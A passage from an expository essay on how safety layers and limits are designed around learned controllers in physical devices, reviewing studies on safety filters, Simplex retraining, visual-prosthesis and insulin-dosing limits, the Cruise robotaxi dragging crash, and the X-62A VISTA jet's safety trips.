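In a more recent experiment, from *Learning When to Act* (2026), controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before sending the next one. Longer intervals mean less communication. Removing the safety layer and its penalty together shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole. This is some evidence for the layer, though the docking results suggest that the penalty may account for much of the difference.

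### When a safety layer costs nothing

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter does not always reduce performance, contrary to what many engineers assume. Under certain conditions, a system with a filter performs as well in the long run as the best controller that never does anything unsafe.

Their proof compares two equations. Let *V*(*s*) be the most reward a controller can expect to collect from state *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor *γ* below 1. If the controller requests *a*, the filter sends *φ*(*s*, *a*), and the device moves to a new state *s*′. Then

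*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of [*r*(*s*, *φ*(*s*, *a*)) + *γ* E *V*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward and E is the average over the states that might follow.

The proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes only unsafe commands. As *a* runs through all possible requests, the command that reaches the machine therefore runs through exactly the safe ones. So the equation is the same as

*V*(*s*) = max over safe *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* E *V*(*s*′)],

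which describes the best safe controller. Because *γ* is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

The proof depends on the filter being perfect, meaning that it is based on the largest safe set. With a smaller set, the second equation is maximised over fewer commands, so its maximum may be lower, as with the robot whose layer underestimates its brakes. The proof also assumes that every training run starts in a safe state and that the machine's behaviour stays the same over time, but motors wear and patients age. It covers the end result of training but not how long training takes.

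Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed command followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback controller, and accepted the command if the car came to a stop. It allowed no violations over five training runs per task. Another filter used a learned estimate of how safe each state was, and it allowed some violations. A car trained with either filter scored at least as well as one trained without a filter, and the first filter produced the highest score of all on the circling task.

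None of the cars trained without the filter and then had it added, so the experiment can't show that training with the filter works better than adding it later. It also leaves out the training of the fallback controller, which took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for each driving task. That much extra training is reasonable if several tasks share the filter.

The learned filter also depended partly on the task. The team tried several thresholds for intervening and kept the ones that best combined high reward with few violations, 0.4 for one task and 0.1 for the other. This is joint design on a small scale, and a different driving controller might have led to different thresholds.

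How early a layer intervenes also affects what the model learns. Hamilton and colleagues compared Simplex switches, which intervene only at the last moment, with filters that make small corrections earlier. Controllers trained with a switch generally performed better in the end, especially when the switch used a safe region calculated in advance. Hamilton and colleagues think late intervention gives the controller more varied experience by letting it explore more.

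### What happens when the layer is gone

A controller that does well with a safety layer may have learned to avoid danger or to rely on the layer, and switching the layer off shows which. In the drone experiment, doing so cut the score of the controller with the medium penalty from 214.1 to 31.2. The controller with ten times that penalty scored 210.7 with or without the layer, although its results without it varied widely. The larger penalty therefore removed most of the dependence and lowered the score with the layer on by only about 3 points out of 250.

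Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers sometimes come to depend on the layer. When the switch simulated the backup's path instead of using a region calculated in advance, the share of successful two-dimensional dockings fell from 92 percent with the layer to 34 percent without it. With a penalty, the share fell less, from 73 percent to 46 percent. In three dimensions, the penalised controllers did about as well without the layer as with it, and none of the pendulum controllers trained with PPO and either of these methods showed any dependence. Even with the same method, whether a controller became dependent varied with the random start.

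The proof by Oh and colleagues does not rule out a controller that depends on the filter. A controller could output an unsafe command in every cycle and still count as optimal, because only the filtered command affects its reward.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say a controller's dependence on its safety filter isn't a problem as long as the filter stays on. That seems right for a filter that nobody can disable, but pilots can switch off Auto GCAS, and any filter's software can crash. A controller that doesn't depend on the filter can still be unsafe without it. In the drone experiment, every method produced controllers that broke limits once the filter was off, including those whose scores barely changed. Makers who train a model with a filter should at least test it without the filter in a simulator, where the test takes little effort.

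### Retraining after an intervention

In the original Simplex design, a backup controller took over when the main controller made a dangerous request, and it kept control until a person re-enabled the main one. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that retrains the main controller, a neural network, while the backup is in control. The network keeps running during this time. At each step, the system simulates the effect of the network's request and adds the result to a pool of examples, with a large penalty if the request was dangerous. It then updates the network. The backup controller and the rule for switching to it never change, so the safety argument still holds.

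The system can then simulate the retrained network for a set number of steps and return control to it if the switch wouldn't act in that time, or it can wait to return control until the machine is well away from danger. Phan and colleagues used the second method on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the switch acts when the rover is about to come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves room for several steps before the switch could act again.

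In 10,000 runs through a field of 12 obstacles, the switch acted in 456, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. Retraining had cut the number of runs that would have triggered the switch from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The improvement wasn't steady, and after 20,000 updates more runs were timing out than before retraining. Still, the 71,000 updates improved the network more than 3 million further steps of ordinary training did, probably because they concentrated on situations that the network handled badly.

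The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the gain may be specific to that layout. A simulated artificial pancreas improved even more, from 1,000 dangerous runs out of 1,000 to none, but Phan and colleagues had deliberately cut its initial training short. Their safety rule covered only low glucose, so a network that gave too little insulin would never have triggered the switch to the backup, which turned the pump off.

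The choice of training examples strongly affects whether a network learns to avoid dangerous requests. On a pendulum, Phan and colleagues penalised some networks for their dangerous requests and trained others on the safe commands that replaced those requests. Networks trained on the replacements made a dangerous request in all 1,000 test runs, while penalised networks made none. Training data that contains only the corrected command has no record of the network's mistake. Similarly, in the docking experiment, controllers that learned from corrected commands never docked.

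Even so, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* favors using the backup's commands for retraining, because this requires no simulation and takes fewer resources. Makers who can't simulate their device accurately may have no other option.

### Letting the monitor use the model

In Neural Simplex, Bansal and colleagues change what the control layer can use without making it less strict. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program finds obstacles with lidar. The program is certain to find an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. This determines a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned driving model misses an obstacle, the layer brakes to a full stop.

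In Synergistic Simplex, the layer also receives the lane boundaries the driving model detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away.

The team recorded the driving model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, to imitate a model that had missed it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car completed 10 percent of routes with Perception Simplex and 70 percent with the version that used lane information. Those runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the driving model alone, which drove too fast for the layer to guarantee a stop. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the driving model alone hit it every time, and both versions of the layer prevented every collision. Each result comes from ten runs in clear daylight without traffic.

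Information can also flow from the layer to the model. When a plan is dangerous, the layer first sends the obstacle's position to the planner, which produces another plan. The layer accepts the new plan only if it passes the same check, and otherwise brakes. This can't weaken the guarantee, since every plan the car carries out has either passed the check or is the layer's own safe action. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way. It succeeded when the planner changed lanes before the car reached the zone where the layer would brake. The driving model in the lane experiment couldn't accept constraints from the layer, so Bansal and colleagues never tested both directions in one system.

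### How much independence is lost

The main objection to joint design is that deliberately linking the two parts makes them more likely to fail together. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit a safety layer from using output that nobody can verify.

They reply that the layer may use some outputs but not others. Perception Simplex guarantees that the car won't crash if obstacle detection alone fails. This guarantee still holds if the borrowed output neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. They argue that lane detection qualifies because a car that can't find its lane is dangerous whatever the safety layer does, much as a car without brakes is. But if the monitor used a processing stage that also supplied the obstacle detector, a single fault there could disable both.

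The guarantee doesn't cover failures of lane and obstacle detection at the same time, and there the borrowed information adds risk. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9 if nothing intervenes, and a lane error misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. These figures are invented. When both detectors fail, the probability of a crash is

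- 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.92 without a safety layer,
- 0.2 with Perception Simplex, and
- 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex.

The extra risk nearly triples the chance of a crash here, though Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. Whether the increase matters depends on how often both detectors fail together, and a shared cause would make joint failures much more common.

In the experiment's car, errors in detecting lanes and obstacles could have a shared cause. Both detections are outputs of one end-to-end network, and such outputs typically share most of their early layers. Bansal and colleagues count them as independent because neither feeds into the other, but a fault in the shared layers could corrupt both. The results can't show whether this happens, because the team assumed correct lane detection throughout. A safer version might let lane information relax the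 braking rule only when it matches a separate source, such as a stored map.

Retraining can also weaken the safeguard without changing it. A penalty for triggering the switch rewards the network for making safe requests, but also for making dangerous ones that the switch fails to catch. Such gaps may exist if the switch is approximate rather than exact. Phan and colleagues measured improvement mainly by counting how often the switch would have acted, which couldn't show whether the network had learned to make dangerous requests that the switch misses. The remedy is to test the retrained network with a check that was not used in its training.

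### No device built in both orders

None of these studies builds the same device twice, once starting from the control layer and once from the model. The drone experiment comes closest, but all its controllers flew behind the same filter. Makers who chose the model first would design a wrapper around its mistakes, and nobody did this for the controllers trained without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues leave to future work a narrower comparison between correcting a controller during training and retraining it afterwards.

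These two papers also don't test the full loop of retraining the network and revising the control layer. Neural Simplex retrains the network but never revises the switch, and Synergistic Simplex revises only the layer.

To compare the design orders directly, researchers would give teams the same hazards, hardware and budget, assign each team an order, and test the finished devices on faults that none of the teams had seen. They would need many teams, because one skilled engineer could easily affect the results more than the design order. Using a simulated device and a class of engineering students would make the study affordable.

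## Can the limits be written before the model is known?

Fixing the control layer first assumes that makers can write adequate limits before they have a model. Existing studies can test this assumption even without a direct comparison of the design orders. Whether it holds depends on what each limit has to refer to.

| Grade of limit | Example | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | No more than 8 N·m of torque | The command |
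| Response limit | Never go too fast to stop before the wall | The command, the measured state, and equations for the body or machine |
| Recognition limit | Stop if a child is in the road | Something that can recognise a child |

### Output limits

A visual prosthesis gives some blind people a crude form of sight by stimulating the retina or the brain through an array of electrodes. In the newest designs, a network turns each camera image into a pattern of electrical pulses. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzing the brain*, checked such networks against four limits:

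- Each pulse must fit into its cycle. A pulse has two phases of *p* milliseconds each, and at a frequency of *f* hertz a cycle lasts 1000/*f* milliseconds, so 2*p* can't exceed 1000/*f*. At 100 hertz, for example, two phases of 6 milliseconds don't fit into a 10-millisecond cycle.
- The charge at each electrode, which is *p* times the current, must stay below 0.628 microcoulombs in the retina and 0.0204 in the brain.
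- The current through all electrodes together must stay below 6 milliamperes in the retina and 3.6 in the brain.
- No more than 100 of the 225 retinal electrodes, or 30 of the 60 in the brain, may be active at once.

The values come from the surgical manual of an existing implant, specifications from the US Food and Drug Administration, published studies and clinical experts. They pass the deletion test because none depends on a network.

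Downing and colleagues tested six retinal networks and three for the visual cortex, all in simulation. Developers had trained most of them to produce a recognisable picture, with no penalty for exceeding the limits. The team looked for violations with fuzzing, a method for finding crashes in ordinary software. Their program starts with a few images and repeatedly rotates, blurs, brightens or otherwise alters them. If an altered image produces a new kind of stimulation, the program keeps it and alters it further.

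The search found violations in both families of networks. The original retinal network produced more than 500,000 impossible pulses and excess charges. That number doesn't show how often a user would receive a bad pulse, because the search was designed to find them. On 10,000 ordinary test images, the retinal model produced no impossible pulses, although fuzzing showed that they could occur. A team that ran the model first and wrote checks only for the faults it saw would therefore have had no check for impossible pulses.

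Retraining didn't remove the need for limits either. When developers penalised long pulses and high frequencies together, the network produced fewer impossible pulses but exceeded the charge limit more often. Penalising long pulses alone reduced the charge violations but increased violations of the total-current limit. The cortical networks had a built-in charge cap of 0.02176 microcoulombs, about 7 percent above the limit. Their electrodes that exceeded the limit were usually at that cap. Lowering the cap to the limit would have prevented all of these charge violations, and the developers could have done so without knowing anything about the network.

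Clinical systems usually have firmware or hardware that clips, rescales or drops unsafe pulses. Downing and colleagues accept that this prevents immediate harm but object that it hides the network's faults from the people who could fix them. That seems a good reason to record every correction, but not a reason to delay writing the limits.

The makers can't easily settle in advance how to correct a pattern that breaks a limit. If the limit is 100 retinal electrodes and a network activates 130, the layer has to switch off 30, but the limit doesn't specify which. Switching off the 30 weakest might erase a faint doorway and leave a bright but useless reflection. To choose well, the makers need to know how the network represents a scene. They can still write the limit first, with a crude correction such as switching everything off, and improve the correction later.

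The numbers are also less certain than they look, and a better network wouldn't resolve that uncertainty. Downing and colleagues note that some patients may need lower limits, and that nobody knows how much clinical harm exceeding a limit by a given amount would do.

### Response limits

An output limit protects a patient only if a given command has roughly the same effect every time, but the effect of a given insulin dose varies. A dose that one person needs after a meal could be dangerous for another person, or for the same person before a run.

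Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, put output limits on a controller that plans with a learned model of glucose. Every five minutes, the planner proposes a dose, and the safety layer replaces it with the nearest dose *a* that satisfies

0 ≤ *a* ≤ 3.0 units and |*a* − *a*₋₁| ≤ 0.75 units,

where *a*₋₁ is the previous dose. Mathematicians call this replacement a projection. It guarantees that every dose obeys both limits, but as Zhang and colleagues say themselves, it doesn't guarantee safe glucose.

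The gap between those two guarantees is large. With the full controller, the virtual patients used an average of 46.2 units of insulin a day. Suppose a fault made the planner request the maximum dose continuously, starting from zero. The layer would allow 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and then 3.0 units, and would continue at 3.0. After 85 minutes, the pump would have delivered 46.5 units, more than an average day's supply, without breaking either limit. (In another passage, the paper gives the maximum as 10 units per dose, which would be looser still.)

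Like the orthosis's rate limit, the limit on changes slows reductions. If the last dose was 3.0 units and the planner outputs zero because glucose is falling, the layer as written would still deliver 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 units over the next three doses, a total of 4.5 units. An exemption for reductions would fix this, and the makers could write it without seeing any model.

In the simulations, ten virtual patients spent an average of 3.8 percent of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, just inside the usual clinical target of 4 percent. The worst-off fifth spent 11 percent of the time there, or about 2.6 hours a day. (A later comparison in the paper gives 7.3 percent for this group.) When 5 percent of the glucose readings went missing at random, this group's figure rose to 37.4 percent, about nine hours a day, although every dose was still within the programmed limits.

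In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the layer changed every dose the planner proposed, by 1.665 units on average. They say the limits may have been too tight, the proposals too aggressive, or both. The planning method may also have contributed. The planner applies the projection to each possible dose before scoring it, so that its predictions match what the pump will do. As with the filters that Oh and colleagues studied, only the corrected command counts, so the planner isn't penalised for proposing doses outside the limits.

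Zhang and colleagues also tried limits that varied with each patient's sensitivity to insulin and risk group.

| | Same limits for everyone | Limits set for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Proposed doses changed | 100% | 72% |
| Average change | 1.665 units | 0.86 units |

The improvement in glucose is small, and the paper gives no uncertainty range for it, but there is a sound reason to expect an improvement. Suppose a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL in one patient and 60 in another. If both start at 150, a dose of 2 units takes the first patient to a healthy 90 and the second to a dangerous 30. A useful limit therefore has to cap the predicted fall in glucose, including the effect of earlier doses not yet absorbed.

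The makers can write the form of that limit before choosing a dosing model. They can't set the number until they have a patient, but it depends on the patient's body and not on the network. Zhang and colleagues set their patient-specific limits without using the controller's test results. Response limits can therefore still be written first if the equations behind them are good enough, which is usually true for a cart with known brakes but may not be for a teenager who skips lunch and plays football.

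### Recognition limits

The makers of a delivery robot might write "never enter the road when a car is approaching." But the robot receives only pixels and distances, and no formula defines a car in terms of pixels. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses almost the same example to explain why engineers struggle to specify what a vision model should do. In effect, the training examples are the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image.

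Even the operational design domain may depend on recognition. Suppose a car may drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can establish that the car is on a motorway, but detecting fog may require a camera and a learned model. If that model misses the fog, the car will keep driving in conditions its makers excluded. The earlier runway monitor avoided this problem because it relied on position and attitude, but fog has no equally simple measurement.

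The required accuracy is also hard to set in advance. The National Academies recommend that designers first collect some data, train a trial version, and plot its accuracy against the amount of data. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 8 percent of pedestrians after training on 10,000 images, 4 percent after 40,000, and 2 percent after 160,000. Each halving of the miss rate takes four times as much data. If the trend continues, reaching 1 percent will take 640,000 images, and reaching 0.1 percent will take 64 million. A team that wrote 0.1 percent into its requirements before the trial probably couldn't collect enough data to meet them.

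Once the team has the curve, it might accept 1 percent and add a radar, or lower the robot's top speed so that it has more chances to see each pedestrian. According to the National Academies, choosing the target means balancing the cost of data against the remaining errors and the cost of dealing with them elsewhere in the design. The control layer therefore has to compensate for an error rate that nobody knows until some training is done. This is the best evidence against settling everything about the control layer first.

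The model need not come first. The National Academies' process starts with hazard analysis and a catalogue of driving or working situations, before anyone collects data. Trial training then supplies the numbers. Makers can also write some rules that allow for uncertainty before they know how large it will be. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and look again from closer range. The makers still need a trained model to decide how much doubt should trigger that rule.

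Starting with the model also lets designers run it early, but the trial may not reveal the faults that matter most. A device that operates among the public needs an out-of-distribution monitor, but designers who can collect examples of unfamiliar objects will usually train the model on them, which makes them familiar. Designers can hold some examples back for testing, but they can't confirm before deployment that these resemble the unfamiliar objects the device will encounter.

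### A driving rule that leaves recognition out

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is an attempt to define safe driving without reference to any particular driver or network. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wrote formulas for a few principles, such as not hitting the car in front and taking care where visibility is poor.

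The rule for following another car gives the shortest safe distance as

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as *B*. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at *a* during that time, and then brakes only at *b*. The first two terms are the distance it covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

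If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres. The calculation does not depend on how the rear car chooses its speed, so engineers could write the rule before a network exists and apply it to any network afterwards.

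This rule is a response limit whose inputs come from recognition. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the sensors report 20 m/s, the true safe distance is 51.3 metres, and a car that follows the rule perfectly is 11 metres too close. If the sensors miss the front car altogether, the software can't apply the formula. Rules about lanes and right of way require even more recognition, because the software has to identify which lane each vehicle is in and determine who should give way.

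The three researchers deal with sensing separately, mainly by combining sensing systems they expect to fail independently. This separation is useful because the makers then know exactly what the perception system has to supply. But the proof covers only the driving decisions. The rule also depends on assumptions about other people. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it decelerates faster than any value of *B* the makers are likely to choose.

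### A preset response to the wrong collision

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. In January 2024, Cruise published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, including a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Drawing on it, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* describes how the taxi braked just before the impact, hit her at close to its full speed and stopped quickly. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that about 0.05 seconds later it began to pull out of the traffic lane, with her trapped underneath. It reached 7.7 miles an hour and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with injuries.

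The taxi was carrying out a preset response. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a collision-detection subsystem determined whether the car pulled over or stayed still, based on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. After a side impact, the taxi was supposed to pull over to reach a safe state out of the way of traffic, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The subsystem classified this collision as a side impact, although the taxi had run the woman over from the front.

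Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors that Exponent identified. The taxi failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. One of its side cameras showed part of her legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise a trapped person.

Writing the response earlier would not have helped, because the response was appropriate for the collision that the software had wrongly inferred. Testing the perception system first might not have helped either, because tests would rarely include a person lying under the car.

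Staying still could have protected her despite the misreading, because it would have been tolerable after either kind of impact. Pulling over was safe after only one of them. The taxi had already begun to contact Cruise's remote staff for guidance, so a rule could have required it to wait for their answer. Applying that rule requires detecting only that a collision has occurred. Taxis would block more traffic after minor bumps, and other drivers might run into them, but the makers could have weighed those drawbacks before they had any perception model.

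A much cruder check finally stopped the taxi. Its wheels were slipping, and excessive slip triggered a fault response that brought it gradually to a halt. This limit ended the dragging without the software recognising that the woman's body was causing the slip, but it acted far too late to prevent her injuries.

### When the learned model is the safety layer

In all these devices, a learned model helps choose the action or interpret the scene, and conventional rules restrain the model. Lee, Menezes and colleagues (2026) reversed these roles in *Data‐Driven Feedback Identifies Focused Ultrasound Exposure Regimens for Improved Nanotheranostic Targeting*.

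The blood-brain barrier keeps most drugs in the blood from reaching the brain. Doctors can open it briefly by injecting tiny gas bubbles into the blood and making them vibrate with focused ultrasound. If the bubbles vibrate too violently, they collapse and can damage the brain. A collapse produces noise across a wide band of frequencies, called a broadband emission.

A conventional controller adjusts the ultrasound pressure to keep the bubbles vibrating at a target strength, and cuts the pressure sharply when it detects a broadband emission. By then a bubble may already have collapsed. Lee and colleagues kept this controller and its emergency rule, and added a small network that uses the signal from each pulse to predict whether the next pulse will cause an emission. If the network predicts one, it overrides the controller, which then cuts the pressure as if the emission had already happened.

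The network has a single hidden layer of ten artificial neurons, and the team developed it with 54,040 recordings from 114 mice. On test data, it predicted 807 of 861 emissions, or 94 percent, but it also raised 744 false alarms, so only 52 percent of its alarms were correct. From the published counts, it raised a false alarm on about 7.5 percent of harmless pulses, which is a specificity of about 92.5 percent. The paper gives a specificity of 99 percent, but that figure is the share of "safe" predictions that were correct.

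False alarms matter less here than in a pacemaker because they only weaken the treatment briefly. In healthy mice at a demanding target strength, the conventional controller caused 14 emissions in 1,048 pulses, while the one with the network caused one. Each group had only two animals, with four treated spots in each.

The results in rats were mixed. In one experiment on rats with brain tumours, emissions followed 0.24 percent of pulses with the network and 0.76 percent with ultrasound at a constant pressure. In the last experiment, on another strain, the rates were 0.98 percent with the network and 0.44 percent without it. Lee and colleagues take both rates being below 1 percent as a sign that the network's safety carries over between strains. But the rate with the network was more than double the rate without it, so the result gives little support to that claim. These experiments didn't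 include the conventional controller without the network, so they can't show what the network contributed in rats.

A fixed limit on pressure, the natural output limit for this device, would work poorly because the danger depends on how many bubbles are in the vessels at that moment. The team also found no simple relationship between pressure and the predicted risk. The makers could define the hazard in advance as noise 6 decibels above the background, but they had no formula to predict it, so they learned one from data.

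Part of this device's safety layer is learned, so the device doesn't fit a contrast between a conventional control layer and a learned model. The conventional controller came first, and its emergency rule passes the deletion test, but the predictive protection is lost if the network is removed. It makes more sense to ask which functions the makers can fix first than which component. Here they could first fix the emergency rule and the permitted response to a prediction, but not the predictor.

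Because the network can only trigger a reduction in pressure, a missed prediction leaves the patient no worse off than before, as long as the treatment stays the same. But Lee and colleagues want to use the added protection to treat at higher pressures, where a missed prediction could do damage that the old, gentler treatment would have avoided.

### What each position must concede

If the control layer is fixed first, the limits that are easiest to write may do little to prevent harm. The virtual patients with the most low glucose received doses within every programmed limit. Where safety depends on recognition, makers can define the hazards, the permitted responses and the fallback early, but they have to leave some thresholds blank. They should at least specify the test that will set each of these thresholds, or the thresholds will probably be set to whatever the chosen model achieves.

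Choosing the model first doesn't help designers write output limits, because the amount of charge that damages tissue doesn't depend on the network. They also can't rely on early trials to reveal every fault they need to guard against, since 10,000 test images missed a fault that fuzzing found.

Joint design has a different weakness. Its supporters learn from the safety layer's interventions, but a high intervention rate doesn't show whether the model or the safety layer is wrong. When a layer changes every proposed dose, a team under pressure could loosen the limits until the interventions stop. Zhang and colleagues instead reset the limits to match each patient's insulin sensitivity, and both the interventions and the time spent with low glucose fell.

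## Does the protection survive a change of controller?

Many devices will outlast their first learned model. A delivery robot might get a new one every few months while its motors, brakes and control layer stay the same for years. Supporters of fixing the control layer first claim that this makes replacing the model safe and saves design work, because limits that pass the deletion test still apply to the new model and don't have to be redesigned.

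The proof by Hobbs and colleagues supports the safety claim, but it assumes the safety mechanism is still connected, which depends on the people who install the new controller.

### A jet with a safety system from the 1990s

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental flight controls. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the jet's system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands control to a safety pilot on board. In 2022 the jet received computers that could run learned models, but the trips stayed the same.

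The trips work like a Simplex switch whose final backup is a person. They pass the deletion test because they were in service two decades before a network first controlled the jet.

Two military research programmes flew their learned agents on the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights in 16 days. Engineers could change the agent on board in minutes, and in several cases pilots completed tests for both programmes within hours of each other. An official from one programme said the design of the safety trips was key to this pace, because his team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

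Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that one of the programmes later changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight. The team probably could not have kept up this pace if every version had needed the usual testing for airborne software.

The number of lines of code is an awkward measure of how much the learned part changed, though, because retraining a network changes its weights but may not change the code. Kohler also doesn't break the total down by component.

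### What the pilot and the test conditions contributed

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their own switch to disengage the learned agents during the 2023 dogfights against crewed F-16s, but gives no count of automatic trips. Without that count, it is hard to know how much the flights relied on the old system. If no trip occurred, the agents stayed within the limits and the flights didn't test the protection.

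The test conditions also removed some hazards. In December 2022 the opposing aircraft existed only in software, so the X-62A couldn't collide with them. With real opponents, the team flew defensive manoeuvres before letting the aircraft approach nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, which leaves a human pilot very little time to notice and correct a bad turn. Safety then probably depended mostly on how the team had planned the encounter.

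The team always flew with both the trips and a safety pilot, so the results can't separate their effects. Twenty-one flights would also be too few to reveal a rare failure. Even if each flight had a 13 percent chance of a serious failure, the team would complete all 21 without one about 5 percent of the time. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying, but that is a test-planning category, not a measured accident rate.

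The case for faster replacement is better supported, although the evidence comes from people who ran the programmes, and more recent flights suggest that it has limits. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 interceptions of a real T-38 jet in eight flights, with an agent that used live data from an infrared sensor. Integrating the agents with the aircraft and testing them on the ground took three months, which the company considers quick. Engineers can probably swap agents in minutes only after fitting them to the aircraft's interface.

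EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* dates these tests to April 2026. In a parallel programme that month, the school installed another company's agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The 1990s trips presumably didn't cover everything the testers now wanted to restrict, so a layer that survives a change of controller can still need additions because the new controller does more.

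A safety pilot is still aboard every test flight, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, but an insulin pump has no such backup to take over while its wearer sleeps.

### A neural network that copies its predecessor

An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control program. Its developers made a similar argument for a fixed layer. In one early design, the bottom layer communicates with the sensor and the pump, the middle layer prevents low glucose, and the top layer recommends doses. A team can introduce the protection first and later replace the top layer without changing the other two.

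The field broadly took this route. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (Kovatchev, 2018) describes a roadmap that started with automatic protection against low glucose, using a system that shut off the pump when the sensor reading fell below a threshold. The next step was to keep glucose within a range, and only then to aim for a target.

Kovatchev's centre at the University of Virginia (UVA) has since replaced a controller with a neural network and tested it on patients. The original controller uses model predictive control, which forecasts glucose with a mathematical model of the patient and chooses the doses with the best forecast. The team trained the network to give the same doses, using about 4.5 million simulated days of the original controller's operation. The practical reason, according to UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study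 Finds* (2024), is that the network needs a sixth of the computation and so could run on the pump itself.

A second trial used a much smaller network in AIDANET, a system that can dose insulin without the wearer announcing meals. The table combines figures from *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) and *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025).

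| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 adults | 6 adults |
| Time on each system | 20 hours, in a hotel | 7 days, in daily life |
| Network compared with | The controller it imitates | Each person's usual commercial system |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL, network | 86.08% | 66.4% |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL, comparison | 87.25% | 63.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, network | 1.88% | 1.6% |
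| Time below 70 mg/dL, comparison | 1.79% | 0.9% |

In the first trial, time below range differed by about a minute a day. MedPath's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, states that the study was too small to test formally whether the network was as good as the original.

It is weak evidence about safety layers in any case, because the new controller was nearly the same as the old one. When the team ran both programs on identical inputs, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. Even if every difference had been in the same direction, the total would have been only about 0.74 units a day. Any safety layer that suited the original would have checked almost the same requests from the new controller.

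It is also unclear which safeguards stayed outside the network. The registry entry lists the same software platform, research pump and glucose sensor for both controllers, but it doesn't mention a separate safety module. If the original controller contained its own protection against low glucose, the network learned an approximation of that too, and the replacement moved the protection from ordinary code into trained weights. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the investigators stressed that such networks need external safety supervision.

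The smaller network in the second trial was also a close copy. In 99 percent of cases, its small doses were within 0.0317 units of the original's, and it never deviated when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1 percent would be about three doses a day. A safety layer exists for cases like these, so the size of those deviations matters more than the average deviation.

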